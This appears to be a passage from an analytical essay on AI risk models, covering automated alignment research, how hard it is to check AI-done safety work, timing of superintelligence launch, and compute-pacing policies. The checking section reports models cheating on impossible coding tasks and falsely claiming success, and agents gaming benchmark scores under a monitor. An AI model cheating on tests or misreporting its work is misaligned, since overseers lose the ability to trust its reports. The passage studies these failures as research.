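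The most relevant measure would be the share of a new model's serious problems that researchers find through interpretability before release. They can't count the problems they miss, so they can calculate this share only for planted flaws, or years later when the missed problems have been discovered.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a target of this kind in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. The 2025 results fell far short of that, since a method that gives insight on a quarter of prompts can't be relied on to find most problems. The target date hasn't passed, but Amodei's later position suggests he wants more time. Gan cites Amodei's 2026 argument that slowing capability gains could give researchers an extra year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing.

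### When AI does the safety research

The growth rates above describe a field in which people do most of the work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *AI for AI Safety* (2025) that safety research can't keep relying mainly on people if AI starts to do capability research, because a fixed number of human safety researchers would fall further behind with every model. He describes two feedback loops, one in which better AI speeds up capability research and another in which it speeds up safety work, including risk evaluation. He hopes for a period when models are capable enough to help greatly with safety but not yet capable enough to take control, and thinks developers should use that period to put as much AI labour as they can into safety.

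Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) asks whether people could trust alignment research done by AI. He is more optimistic about experimental work, where people can check a result by replicating it, than about conceptual work, where they have to judge an argument. He argues that automating the experiments first would help with the conceptual work, because better experiments could show how models generalise and how to supervise them.

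*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence on the experimental part. Agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a literature survey, chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks. The agents shared their results and started again.

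Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. They rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability, and barred agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model or training on the benchmarks.

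The top method also beat the untrained model on all ten failures when tested on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. But the failures did not disappear. The full system closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap in two comparisons on flattery.

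For comparison, 28 human safety researchers submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and report the best, while the people had one attempt and never saw a result. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, across 30 runs of each kind.

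An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips used to train the models, and a person cost $150 an hour. At those prices, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, less than seven hours of one researcher's time. If such agents become common, staff numbers will stop being a useful measure of research effort.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what a developer would need. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated behavioural audit of the ten failures. The released version, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72 percent.

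All of this concerns failures that people had already identified and could measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They expect harder failures to appear only when models work for days at a time, so each experiment would take much longer than half an hour of training. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

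### Checking the results

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, develop the objection further in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They assume that the AI systems doing the research are not trying to sabotage anything. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

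Capability research has fewer of these tasks. A developer trains a model, measures its performance and changes the training if the result is poor. The corresponding test for alignment would be to give a powerful model a chance to cause serious harm and see whether it does, which nobody can do safely. Alignment researchers instead rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model and experiments on weaker models, and must judge what the results imply for the powerful model.

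AI systems that do research could make these judgements less reliable. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. The errors may also be unlike human ones, and there may be too much research for people to review properly. Tests of current models give some support to these concerns. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of cases. Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method hoping for a lucky score. But their tasks were possible, their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a monitor read the code.

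Even sound papers can lead to a wrong conclusion if their errors are linked. Suppose ten studies all find a model safe, and each has a 30 percent chance of missing the danger if the model is in fact unsafe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, and all miss the danger whenever that assumption is false, the chance is at least 5 percent. AI systems that do research and share weights and training are especially likely to share assumptions.

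The output of safety research could therefore accelerate while protection grows slowly. More research could even increase the risk, if a large body of convincing but mistaken work persuades a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Gan's formula doesn't allow for this, because in it safety knowledge can only reduce the hazard.

The objection is weakest for failures like the one in the agents' experiment, where a benchmark exists and the fix carries over to new tests. Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how much alignment research deals with such failures. A modeller who expects AI to speed up safety research has to guess the proportion, and the guess strongly affects the projection.

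### Correlated growth rates

The growth rates of capability and safety research tend to rise together when AI does both kinds of research, or when the same research serves both purposes. A Monte Carlo analysis that draws the rates independently will then include too many futures in which one field advances quickly while the other stands still.

How much this matters depends on the correlation, ρ. Let a and b be the logarithms of the yearly growth factors of capability and safety. The logarithm of their ratio grows by a − b a year, and its variance is

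Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2ρ × SD(a) × SD(b)

where SD is the standard deviation. A positive correlation makes the last term larger and the spread smaller. The following table applies this to the wiki's growth rates, with their ranges treated as 90 percent intervals as before.

| Correlation between the two rates | 90 percent interval for the five-year ratio | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
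| −0.5 | 3.5 to 375 | 108 |
| 0 (independent) | 5 to 250 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 to 154 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 13 to 103 | 8 |
| 1 | 19 to 69 | 3.7 |

The middle of the distribution stays at about 36 throughout, but independent sampling exaggerates both the best and the worst cases when the true correlation is positive.

The correlation could also be negative. Safety and capability research compete for the same chips and people, so a developer under commercial pressure may speed up one by taking resources from the other. In that case independent sampling understates the spread. AI labour pushes the correlation back up, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

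Speeding up both kinds of research equally does not close the gap either. Suppose AI makes both twice as fast, so that two years of progress happen in one. Capability then grows 6.25-fold a year and safety 1.44-fold. The ratio of capability to safety grows about 1,500-fold in five years instead of 39-fold, because those five years contain ten years of progress at the original pace.

In Gan's main scenario, the tenfold speed-up from better AI applies only to capability research. If AI also sped up safety learning by the same factor at each level of capability, and the models' dangers and the 18-month takeoff stayed the same, then under Gan's equations safety knowledge would divide the final hazard by 28 instead of a little less than five. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 41 percent. If AI sped up only half of safety learning, perhaps the half that people can check,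 the probability would be about 56 percent.

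## Models in which compute growth only sets the date

In these models, compute growth determines only when a dangerous system is launched. Safety research lowers the risk a little each year until then, and the projection is the risk that remains at launch. Faster compute growth therefore raises the projected risk only by leaving fewer years for research.

### The value of a year of safety research

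*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) asks whether people should want superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field, to arrive sooner or later. McAleese applies Bostrom's distinction between state and step risks to the whole world instead of one developer's models. Nuclear war and asteroid strikes are state risks, and the creation of the first superintelligence is a step risk. Soon after that creation, either a catastrophe has happened or an aligned system exists that can prevent all later catastrophes.

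McAleese sets the starting risk by considering how likely a catastrophe would be if someone created superintelligence today. With no alignment research, the probability might be 90 percent or more. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI this century at 10 percent, but his estimate assumes that humanity makes a serious effort to reduce the risk. Researchers had done only a limited amount of alignment work by 2022, so McAleese chooses a figure in between, 50 percent.

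The rate of improvement is also a judgement. Progress could slow as researchers use up the easy problems, or speed up as more people join the field and the models they study come to resemble the final system. McAleese guesses that these effects combine to make progress roughly linear, with each year of research removing about one percentage point of risk. McAleese's estimate that alignment would take about 50 years to solve implies the same rate, but it isn't extra evidence, because the two estimates are the same assumption if risk starts at 50 percent and progress is steady.

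McAleese calls these numbers very uncertain but thinks an error of up to a factor of ten is acceptable, because the risks being compared differ by far more than that. This is true of the state risks. On Ord's figures, natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together add about 0.003 percent a year, or about 3 percent over a delay of 1,000 years. A year of research therefore removes about 300 times as much risk as a year of waiting adds.

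The comparison is much closer for other dangerous technologies. McAleese combines Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies into a risk of about 8 percent this century, similar to Ord's figure for AI. Spread evenly over the century, that is 0.08 percentage points a year. If safety research removed a tenth as much risk as McAleese assumes, a year's delay would reduce AI risk by barely more than this. The calculation also assumes that an aligned superintelligence would end all the other risks. If it ended only some of them, delay would add less risk.

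The order in which technologies arrive matters too. If superintelligence comes first and is aligned, it can help people through later dangers, whereas if it comes last, they must survive all the other dangers without it. But bringing AI forward leaves less time for alignment, so McAleese prefers to slow the other dangerous technologies. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue more broadly for speed, because faster progress shortens the time a civilisation spends at each dangerous level of technology and a richer society is willing to give up more for safety. They consider speeding up all technology together, so their argument doesn't directly support faster growth in AI compute alone.

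McAleese mentions one way in which compute growth would do more than set the date. Cheaper hardware would let more organisations build superintelligence, including some too small to afford a safety team, and many developers racing each other would be harder to coordinate. McAleese raises this effect only in the discussion and does not include it in the one-point estimate.

### An illustration with three growth rates

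The following illustrative example assumes that the danger point is 10,000 times today's effective compute and that launching today carries a 50 percent risk. The three growth rates range from hardware growth alone to a high estimate of growth in effective compute.

| | Compute grows 4x a year | Compute grows 10x a year | Compute grows 30x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until the danger point | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
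| Risk on arrival if safety work removes 1 point a year | 43% | 46% | 47% |
| Risk if it removes a tenth of the remaining risk a year | 25% | 33% | 38% |
| Risk if it removes a quarter of the remaining risk a year | 7% | 16% | 23% |

At McAleese's rate of safety progress, projected risk varies by four percentage points across the disputed range of compute growth. It varies by 13 points if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and by 16 if it removes a quarter. The effect of compute growth depends on how productive safety work is, because extra years reduce risk only if the field makes progress.

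When safety work removes a constant fraction of the risk each year, the result has a simple form:

risk on arrival = p₀ × M^(−r/g)

Here p₀ is the starting risk and M is the factor by which compute must grow. The growth rate of compute, g, is the natural logarithm of its yearly growth factor. The corresponding rate for safety work, r, is −ln(1 − f), where f is the fraction of the risk removed each year. The two rates affect the risk only through the ratio r/g, so if both doubled, the dangerous system would arrive in half the time and be just as risky.

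The gap in percentage points shrinks again when safety work is very productive. If researchers removed half of the remaining risk each year, the three arrival risks would be 0.5, 3 and 8 percent. The highest and lowest differ by only about 7 points, although the risk at 30x growth is 15 times the risk at 4x.

The position of the danger point can matter more than the growth rate. If M covered Davidson's range, from 10-fold to a billion-fold, and a tenth of the risk were removed each year, the arrival risk at 10x growth would range from 19 to 45 percent. This spread is wider than the one the three growth rates produce.

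Compute growth affects the risk before a fixed date much more than it affects the eventual risk. In the example, the risk of catastrophe within five years is zero at 4x growth, because the dangerous system doesn't exist yet. At 10x growth, it is 33 percent if safety work removes a tenth a year. The eventual risks differ by only eight points. Two forecasters can therefore disagree widely about the next five years and still nearly agree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe eventually.

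### When waiting pays

The example assumes that someone launches the system as soon as compute allows it. If developers can wait, they have to compare the risk that another year of safety work would remove with the cost of the year. Damon Binder worked out the condition in 2021, in what Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls a minimalist timing model. Humanity faces a constant background risk of extinction, λ, until it launches an aligned superintelligence. The best launch date maximises the chance that humanity survives until the launch and that the launch then goes well. Waiting pays as long as

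risk at launch > λ / (λ + r)

If the background risk λ is 0.1 percent a year and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year, waiting is worthwhile until the launch risk has fallen to about 0.9 percent. That takes 38 years if the launch risk starts at 50 percent. A government that fears for its own survival might put λ at 1 percent a year. It would then accept a launch risk of about 9 percent and wait only 17 years.

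This difference in patience means that better safety work can backfire. If a new technique cuts the launch risk from 12 percent to 5 percent, the government has reason to launch at once, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait. The technique increases the total risk if the government would otherwise have waited until the risk was close to 1 percent, for instance under pressure from other countries.

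Bostrom includes a much larger harm from waiting: the ordinary deaths of people alive today. The model assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cut death rates to those of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If the only alternative were never launching, an immediate launch would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

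When people can choose the date, Bostrom's formula for expected life-years after a launch at time t is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

where m₀ is the death rate before launch, 1/40 a year, and m₁ is the death rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see it by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that would follow. The best moment comes when the launch risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), which gives the delays below.

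| Share of remaining risk removed a year | Launch once risk falls to | Best delay from 20% risk | From 50% | From 80% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

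The paper prints 14.3 years where this table has 31, apparently by mistake, since its own formula gives 31. Delays are longest at intermediate rates of safety progress, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress shortens the wait. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the delay peaks at about 9.6 years, when safety work removes roughly 8 percent of the remaining risk each year.

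McAleese's numbers support launching at once in Bostrom's model, whereas McAleese favours delay. A year of delay removes one point from a 50 percent risk, which gains each person 14 expected years (1 percent of 1,400), and adds about one year of ordinary life. But 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and each of them loses an even chance of 1,400 more years, an average loss of 17.5 years across the population. On average, waiting therefore shortens expected life by 2.5 years. Bostrom and McAleese have the same starting risk and speed of safety research in this comparison. They differ over whether to count the deaths of individuals or only the loss of humanity's future, and measuring growth rates cannot settle that. Bostrom leaves the loss of humanity's future for later work.

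Even among people alive today, the best date depends heavily on how long they expect to live. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a delay of about 13 years for someone who expects to live another 60 years, and about four months for someone who expects to live another ten years.

Other value judgements matter most when safety progress is slow. When the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, discounting future years at 3 percent raises the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. When safety work removes only a hundredth each year, the same discounting raises the delay from zero to 29 years. Making life after the launch twice as good cuts these delays to 6.7 years and zero. When safety work removes half of the risk each year, the best delay stays between three and four years under all of these value judgements.

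Compute growth matters less here than in the three-rate illustration. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date in Bostrom's model is 9.4 years away however fast compute grows. The system becomes possible after 6.6, 4.0 or 2.7 years, depending on the growth rate, so faster growth lengthens the pause before launch from 2.7 years to 5.4 or 6.7 but leaves the launch risk at 19 percent. Compute growth raises the risk only to the extent that developers can't or won't wait. Bostrom notes that leads over competitors now last only a few months, which makes a voluntary pause of several years hard to imagine.

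### Adding dates to Carlsmith's model

The models so far fix the launch date and let the risk fall steadily until then. A model could instead treat the dates of a catastrophe and of a solution to alignment as uncertain, so that the outcome depends on which comes first. An entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest applied this idea to a well-known risk model that Carlsmith published in 2021. Carlsmith's model multiplies the probabilities of six steps that would all have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. It contains no dates, so it can't represent a solution to alignment arriving partway through and stopping the sequence.

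The contest entry changes the model to simulate whether an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment or an unrelated disaster comes first. In 2022, its author surveyed people who work on AI risk about the probability and timing of each step, then ran the model thousands of times with timings drawn from their answers. The probabilities were fixed at the survey averages, so only the timing could change the result. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent.

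The median answers put an AI catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, a few years too late. A model that used only these medians would leave out the roughly 20 percent of respondents who expected the solution first. The drop in AI risk is not all good news, because some of it comes from runs in which nuclear war, a permanent totalitarian government or another disaster came first.

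The author also varied the date when someone invents advanced AI, which faster compute growth would change. Moving it from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk. Each year of delay raised the chance of a good outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, though the author doubted that the model was precise enough to support this figure. McAleese's estimate is ten times larger, mainly because it starts from a much higher risk. The two estimates are close when measured as a share of the remaining risk. Halving the risk over 46 years removes 1.5 percent of it a year, compared with 2 percent in the first year of McAleese's line.

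The drop from 9.8 to 6.7 percent depends on assuming that alignment is solved all at once and that the solution removes the danger completely. Respondents who gave no date for a solution count as believing that none is possible, which raises the risk. An exploratory version assumed that a reliable test for whether a system is aligned would be enough to avert disaster if it came early enough, and the risk fell further. A later invention date should help more when there are more ways to succeed, because there are more chances for one of them to come in time.

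### Whether safety research progresses at a steady rate

McAleese's straight line is hard to defend over a long period. It implies that reducing the risk from 50 to 49 percent takes as long as reducing it from 2 to 1 percent, although the first step removes a fiftieth of the risk and the second removes half. To keep the line straight, researchers would have to become far more productive as the problem came closer to being solved, or their number would have to grow very quickly. McAleese expects diminishing returns at some point, which would bend the line. Over the three to seven years of the illustration, the line's shape matters less than its initial slope.

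Assuming that safety research removes a constant fraction of risk each year avoids this problem, but it implies that each researcher achieves less as the field grows. If the number of technical staff at safety organisations keeps growing by 26 percent a year, each researcher must achieve about a fifth less every year. That might be roughly right if the easiest work comes first, but no one has measured it.

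The following table shows how much this matters. In every row, safety work starts by removing risk at a rate of a tenth a year. The rate then grows, stays constant or shrinks, depending on the row.

| What happens to the rate of safety progress | Risk on arrival at 4x compute growth | At 10x | At 30x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 26% a year with the number of researchers | 9% | 25% | 34% |
| Stays constant | 25% | 33% | 38% |
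| Falls by a fifth a year as easy problems run out | 35% | 38% | 40% |

Compute growth changes the risk by 24 percentage points in the first row and 6 in the last. If the rate of safety research falls by a fifth a year, the risk stays above about 31 percent however long people wait. Estimating the benefit of slower compute growth therefore requires knowing whether safety research is speeding up or slowing down, which its present rate doesn't show.

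Uncertainty about how hard alignment is can produce the same slowdown even if the research doesn't change. Suppose half of the initial 50 percent risk comes from the possibility that alignment is fairly easy, and each year of work removes a quarter of what remains of that half. The other half comes from the possibility that current methods can't solve alignment at all. Expected risk then falls by 12.5 percent in the first year but by only about 1 percent in the eleventh, because nearly all the remaining risk is the kind those methods can't remove. A modeller who projected the early rate forward would be much too optimistic.

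Progress may also jump when researchers get access to the system they are trying to make safe. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes scenarios in which safety work removes 5 or 10 percent of the remaining risk each year until the system exists. After that, it removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for five years, and 2 percent from then on. The first 16 months with the system cut the risk nearly in half. At 5 percent a year, the same reduction would take about 13 years.

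Under these assumptions, faster compute growth can be desirable. In Bostrom's model, if the system is five years away, the starting risk is 50 percent and safety work removes 5 percent a year in the meantime, the best plan is to get the system immediately, if possible, and then pause for 16 months before launching it. The risk at launch would be 26 percent, compared with 20 percent after waiting the five years and then pausing, but in the model the ordinary deaths avoided by launching earlier outweigh the extra risk.

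The recommended pauses depend heavily on the assumed schedule of safety progress. Across the eight scenarios and seven starting risks, 32 of the 44 nonzero pauses end exactly when the rate of safety progress drops, after about four months, 16 months or a little over six years. Assuming a three-year burst of progress would give longer pauses. Bostrom gives reasons to expect a burst, such as being able to test the real system and use it for research, but no evidence of how long one would last.

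In another version, developers don't know the starting risk and learn about it from tests, which they run each time safety work has removed a further 20 percent of the danger. They launch earlier after good results and wait longer after bad ones. Compared with having no tests, the average risk at launch changes by between −3.6 and +1.5 points across the eight scenarios. The risk can rise because some launches happen earlier after good results. The effect is small partly because Bostrom assumes that tests are infrequent and often miss problems.

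A 16-month pause on this schedule would lower the arrival risks in the illustration from 25, 33 and 38 percent to 13, 17 and 20 percent, assuming safety work had removed a tenth of the risk each year until then. The risk with the fastest compute growth and a pause (20 percent) would be lower than the risk with the slowest growth and no pause (25 percent). If the useful safety work only becomes possible that late, most of the years that slower compute growth adds come too early to help much.

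## What a pause achieves while compute keeps growing

The pauses in Bostrom's timing model come after the dangerous system exists, so the compute a developer accumulates while waiting makes no difference. That compute does matter if the developer pauses partway through takeoff. In Gan's scenario, a developer that stops capability research for a year resumes with four times the compute. By the square-root rule, it at first advances twice as fast as it would have from the same capability without a pause. If it paused at the start of takeoff, it reaches the end only 5.2 months later than it would have without pausing.

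The developer therefore spends less time running its most dangerous models before takeoff ends, but also moves from one model to the next more quickly. This could make the pause more or less useful, depending on how speed affects danger and what safety researchers learn in the meantime.

### The value of a month

To isolate the effect of learning, Gan first assumes that the developer resumes exactly the path it left, at the same pace. Extra compute then plays no part, and a month of pause saves this much cumulative hazard:

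value of a month = m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard while paused. The new knowledge reduces all later hazard by a fraction of about m, or m × A in total. Waiting adds w, which is only state hazard because a developer that gains no capability incurs no step hazard.

At the start of Gan's scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 (a 75 percent risk) and w is 0.00235, so a month of pause reduces the hazard by 0.119 − 0.002 = 0.117. Waiting adds little hazard because the first model is not very dangerous. With the same hazard ahead, a month's pause at the start would still reduce the total if safety research were up to fifty times less productive.

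Later months of a pause reduce the hazard less, because earlier ones have already removed part of it. A pause of δ months reduces the cumulative hazard by (1 − e^(−mδ))/m times as much as the first month does, or 7.48 times as much for a year. A year-long pause lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.875, to 0.511, and the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent. Gan chose m to reproduce the AI Futures Project's judgement that careful regulation could reduce the risk to about 40 percent, so this figure is an assumption rather than a finding.

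A month of pause lowers total hazard less as takeoff proceeds. By month 15, three quarters of the hazard is still ahead, but each paused month itself carries a hazard of 0.053, more than twenty times as much as at the start. A month of pause then lowers total hazard by only about 0.036, and after month 15.9 it raises the total. If the developer moves its research compute into safety during the pause, learning is 2.16 times as fast. The first month of pause then lowers total hazard by 0.255, and pausing continues to help until month 16.7. If all the compute serves customers instead, learning is half as fast and pausing stops helping at month 14.8.

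### When safety research achieves nothing

If m is zero, the formula leaves only the hazard added by waiting. A 12-month pause at the start adds 12 × 0.00235, or 0.028, to the cumulative hazard, which raises the probability of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points.

Growing compute reverses this result. When the developer resumes at its usual research share, it crosses every later capability level faster than it would have without the pause. It moves 100 percent faster just after the pause and about 35 percent faster at the end of takeoff, where it spends 74 percent of the original time at each level. Gan calculates that spending less time at these levels reduces state hazard by 0.201. The net change in hazard is 0.028 − 0.201 = −0.173, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 points even with no gain in safety knowledge.

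The pause reduces risk by moving time from dangerous models to a fairly safe one. If every model were equally dangerous to run, the pause would raise the risk, because takeoff would last longer. The pause also has to start early, because the risk it avoids later changes little with the start date, while the risk it adds while the developer waits grows with the danger of the model the developer holds. The two are equal for a pause that starts at month 12.8, and a pause that starts at month 15 raises the overall risk by 7.7 points.

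These figures come from a version of the scenario that Gan refitted to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent. If the models are as dangerous as in the main scenario and safety research achieves nothing, the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 99.6 percent, and the early pause lowers it by only half a percentage point.

### The dispute over unused compute

Gan's result holds only if the step hazard of a capability gain doesn't depend on how fast the developer makes it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the case where danger rises more than proportionally with speed. In that case, catching up faster after a pause could add risk.

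An increase of only a quarter in step hazard after the pause would cancel the benefit, since step hazard totals 0.693 in this version of the scenario and the saving is 0.173. If the step hazard of a given gain rises in proportion to the speed at which the developer makes it, the catch-up would add about 0.29, and the year's pause would raise the risk by about 2.7 points instead of lowering it by 4.7. Nobody has measured how step hazard varies with speed.

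People who worry about compute accumulating during a pause call it an *overhang*. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause can backfire. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project warns that unused compute could lead to a very fast takeoff when an international agreement ends. It considers the problem less serious for domestic rules because they would not last as long. The arithmetic of Gan's scenario supports this distinction. If compute kept doubling every six months through a five-year pause, the developer would resume with about 1,000 times the compute and do research 32 times as fast. Takeoff would then last about one month instead of 18.

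A regulator could also prevent the jump by limiting the developer's research share when it resumes. After a one-year pause, the developer needs only one eighth of its compute to follow the original path, instead of half. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause with research compute moved to safety leaves a 15 percent risk if the developer then keeps to the original pace. If it returns to its usual research share and catches up, the risk is 20 percent, even if the pause comes at the best date and speed adds no danger. Catching up shortens the time spent at dangerous levels, but it also leaves less time for safety research, and that loss matters more when the research is productive. Letting a developer catch up is therefore justified only if safety research is weak and speed doesn't increase the step hazard.

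### When to pause

A pause at the start gives safety researchers only the weakest model to study. A later pause might achieve more if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if lessons from weak models don't apply to stronger ones. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause that shifts research compute to safety, after which the original pace resumes.

| Assumption about safety research | Best start, 18-month takeoff | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best date | Best start, 36-month takeoff |
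|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant productivity, knowledge keeps its value | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points | Month 0 |
| Productivity triples by the end of takeoff | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points | Month 0 |
| Knowledge loses half its value over takeoff | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points | Month 21.3 |
| Both | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points | Month 26.1 |

In an 18-month takeoff, starting the pause on the wrong date makes little difference. Even when both assumptions favour waiting, starting at once loses only three of the 48 points. Month 9.2 is about halfway through the takeoff, but progress accelerates so sharply that the developer has covered only about 18 percent of the capability range by then, and safety research is about 1.2 times as productive as at the start.

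The AI Futures Project argues instead that a slowdown is most valuable late in takeoff, when haste is most dangerous and smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. In Gan's table, productivity triples at most. A much steeper rise would favour later pauses, so the disagreement is largely about how much more safety research a developer could do with its last few models than with its first.

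A limit on the monthly hazard restricts when a pause can start. Under the assumptions in the last row of the table, with an 18-month takeoff and a limit of 0.15 a month, the pause must start between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, too much of what researchers learn has faded by the time the final models arrive. If it starts later, the developer has exceeded the limit before the pause begins. Under a stricter limit of 0.049 a month, no start date works for a 12-month pause, and a pause from the start would have to last 35.5 months.

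### The 2026 pacing proposals

The AI Futures Project published its proposals in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking for government support to develop ways of pacing AI. It sets out four options for the United States, roughly in order of difficulty:

- A temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers.
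- Compute floors, which reserve, for example, 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research.
- A lag on research models, so that companies may use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A cap on risk, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

It recommends choosing either the floors or the lag and considers the risk cap the best option if assessors are competent. The project's members are confident that aggressive pacing should begin by about the time AI fully automates software engineering. Their median forecasts for that date range from 2027 to 2030.

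Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues for an extra year or two of safety work and puts more weight on how a developer would use the time. According to Gan's summary, Amodei argues that today's models make safety work far more productive than it was a few years ago. This suggests a pause in which the research compute goes to safety. The AI Futures Project would also like to include safety research in a pause, but leaves it out of the simplest version because it is hard to separate from capability research.

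Gan compares such rules by adjusting each so that it delays no capability milestone by more than about a year, roughly the time the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if the United States halted. Under that limit, the floors leave 7.7 percent of compute for capability research, and the lag has to be 21 months. Gan refits the model to keep the full-speed risk of catastrophe at 75 percent, and the table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

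| Rule | Safety research 1.5 times as productive as assumed | As assumed | Half | A quarter | Achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | −68 | −59 | −35 | −15 | +5 |
| Pause, research compute to safety | −66 | −55 | −35 | −21 | −5 |
| Pause, all compute to customers | −17 | −12 | −8 | −6 | −4 |
| Lag on research models | −20 | −7 | +6 | +12 | +17 |
| Safety share raised to 25 percent, no delay | −41 | −29 | −15 | −7 | 0 |

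How the developer uses its compute matters more than the delay. Both kinds of pause involve the same amount of delay, but the one that directs compute to safety research removes more than four times as much risk at the assumed productivity. Raising the safety share by giving customers less compute, with no delay, removes half as much risk as the floors do.

The lag performs worst because it slows the developer most when progress is fastest. At that point a model from 21 months ago is far weaker than the current one, so the extra months fall late in takeoff, when the models in use are most dangerous. The floors spread the delay more evenly, but they also lengthen the time spent with dangerous models, so they raise the risk when safety research achieves nothing. An early pause avoids this because the developer waits while its model is still weak.

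The lag reduces risk much more if safety learning depends on the amount of compute and not only on safety's share of it. Researchers then learn more in each later month because compute has grown, and the lag lowers the risk by 36 points. The reduction is 30 points if the final model remains dangerous after takeoff, because knowledge gained late also protects people during that period. The AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late is easier to defend under either assumption.

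### How long an agreement can hold

A country that slows down alone may lose its lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a rival that starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying supplies 81 percent of the rival's initial progress, but there is less to copy as the gap closes. The rival therefore needs 12 months, twice its original lag, to catch a leader that has stopped.

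If both countries race, the combined risk is 80 percent. If the leader alone pauses for a year and moves its research compute to safety, the risk falls to 29 percent, but any longer pause would let the rival overtake. The lag and the risk cap lower the risk from the leader's own models but raise the combined risk, to 87 and 97 percent respectively, because they slow the leader near the end. The rival then catches up, with very capable models and less safety knowledge.

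A mutual pause can last longer. The combined risk falls to 27 percent with a one-year pause, 7 percent with two years and 2.3 percent with three. These figures assume that the first country to finish takeoff also ends the danger from the other. If the other country remains dangerous until it also finishes, the risk is 79 percent with a two-year mutual pause, compared with 99 percent if the countries race.

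Compute growth weakens such an agreement. Both countries' capabilities stay fixed, but their data centres keep growing, so a country that secretly resumes research can advance faster the longer the pause has lasted. The leader has until the rival catches up to discover the breach and respond, and that time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

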